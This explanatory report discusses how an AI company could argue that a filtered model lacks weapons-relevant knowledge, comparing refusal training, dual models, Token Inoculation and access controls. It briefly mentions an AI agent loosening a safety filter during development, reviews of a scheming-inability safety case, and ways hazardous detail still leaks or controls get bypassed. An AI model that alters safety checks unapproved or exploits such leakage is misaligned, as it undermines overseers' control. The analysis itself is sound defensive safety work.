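Developers already compare models with other sources of information. Barrett and colleagues quote an Anthropic definition of a lower-risk system that includes one whose information a search engine could also supply. Habli and colleagues quote a Google DeepMind threshold about helping a non-expert cause severe harm "compared to other means".

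This claim is easier to support than "lacks the knowledge" because it leaves out the widely repeated facts that are hardest to filter out. The company then needs strong evidence of removal only for material that is rare or hard to understand.

Comparing the model with a search engine requires evidence from people, which the training data cannot provide. If 10% of novices completed a harmless stand-in task with a search engine, a trial would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the model doubled the success rate. The company would also have to state which search engine people used and when, since search engines now include AI-written answers.

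Barrett and colleagues note that a developer may have more confidence in a weaker claim. They also warn against using a word such as "uplift" in a stricter sense at the top of the argument than in the evidence below. The company would make this mistake if it showed that novices did no better with its model on one planning task and then announced that the model could not help anyone make a weapon. A claim can also be too narrow. The company could be almost certain of a particular test score, but a score alone is weak evidence about whether the release is safe.

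### What established safety engineering would change

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier safety cases leave out much of the established engineering practice they are named after. In that practice, engineers identify hazards (sources of possible harm) at the start, eliminate those they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and keep the case up to date until the system goes out of use.

Their own example about CBRN weapons starts from the view that developers cannot completely eliminate the hazard by design because there is so much pretraining data. The developers then add refusal training and other safeguards, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under this approach, the imagined company should present its filter as one way of reducing risk. The example doesn't estimate how much each measure helps, so the company couldn't use it to decide when to stop adding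 safeguards.

Several other practices would change the company's case:

- A hazard log would record each known weakness, such as protocols in plain language or a teacher model with no published corpus, and who is responsible for it.
- A person would have to accept the remaining risk. If an AI agent loosened the filter's threshold during development, someone would need to approve the change and answer for it.
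- UK regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The company would have to keep reducing the risk until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The two-stage filter described earlier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so cost would be a poor excuse for omitting one.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. In the imagined case, a later round of distillation could restore what the filter removed, and a reviewer who saw only the pretraining case would not know.

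*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found similar gaps in a real safety case. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to release the model, or whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. They also found no sufficient explanation of how long the case would remain valid. They noted that the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the developer would be working to improve.

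The imagined company has this problem too, since better reasoning improves its product but weakens the premise that the model can't reconstruct missing knowledge. The company should therefore list the events that would end the safety case early, such as adding web search, training on text from a new teacher model, exceeding the agreed exposure to hazardous documents, or discovering a better way to draw out hidden knowledge.

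### If the company cannot show inability

A company could give the public the filtered model and give verified scientists a copy retrained on the removed material, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and having two models would let the company filter a broad domain without denying specialists that knowledge. Testers could also check their methods on the scientists' version, since it would be known to have the knowledge.

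The arguments against having two models are mostly practical. The company has to verify scientists in many countries, and those at small or poor institutions may find it harder to qualify. It also has to protect the second model's weights from theft and keep that model's outputs out of the public model's training data.

A second option is to leave the knowledge in the model and teach it to refuse more precisely. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, call their version Token Inoculation. It has three steps:

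1. During further pretraining, a program inserts a special token before each sentence that it scores as hazardous.
2. In fine-tuning, the model learns to answer hazardous questions when the token comes before the answer, and to refuse the same questions without it.
3. In use, the company's servers never insert the token, so the model should refuse.

Token Inoculation lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. The model's average on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the WMDP score to 1.9% but cut the other average to 47.9%. When the questions had no answer options, the model with Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of the hazardous ones. It also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, compared with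 48.2% after ordinary refusal training.

In 24 further runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively. This fits the earlier finding that filtered models were worse at telling branches of medicine apart. A company that wants its model to help with vaccines but refuse questions about weapons may therefore prefer a model that knows both subjects.

But the method can't support an inability argument, because the knowledge stays in the weights. Lee and colleagues limit it to models whose weights the developer keeps private. Typing the token into a question didn't make the model give the answers. Even so, 6.9% of its responses to hazardous questions still contained usable detail after the training, down from 45%, so someone who asked many questions could collect some of it. Labelling errors also matter, because marking too few sentences left the model more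 willing to give hazardous answers.

The third option is access controls, such as identity checks, limits on use and classifiers that monitor conversations. These don't require a clean corpus, and the company can update them when specialists revise the definition of hazardous material. A red team can also test them directly. But users may find ways around the controls, monitoring reduces privacy, and the controls stop working if someone steals the weights.

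The company can also combine filtering with controls, so that a misuser has to get past both. Suppose there is a 36% chance that the model lacks the knowledge and a 90% chance that the controls would stop a novice from getting it. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is only about 6.4%, although neither is convincing alone. The company would lose much of that benefit if it used the same definition for the filter and the monitor, because both would miss any theme the definition left out.
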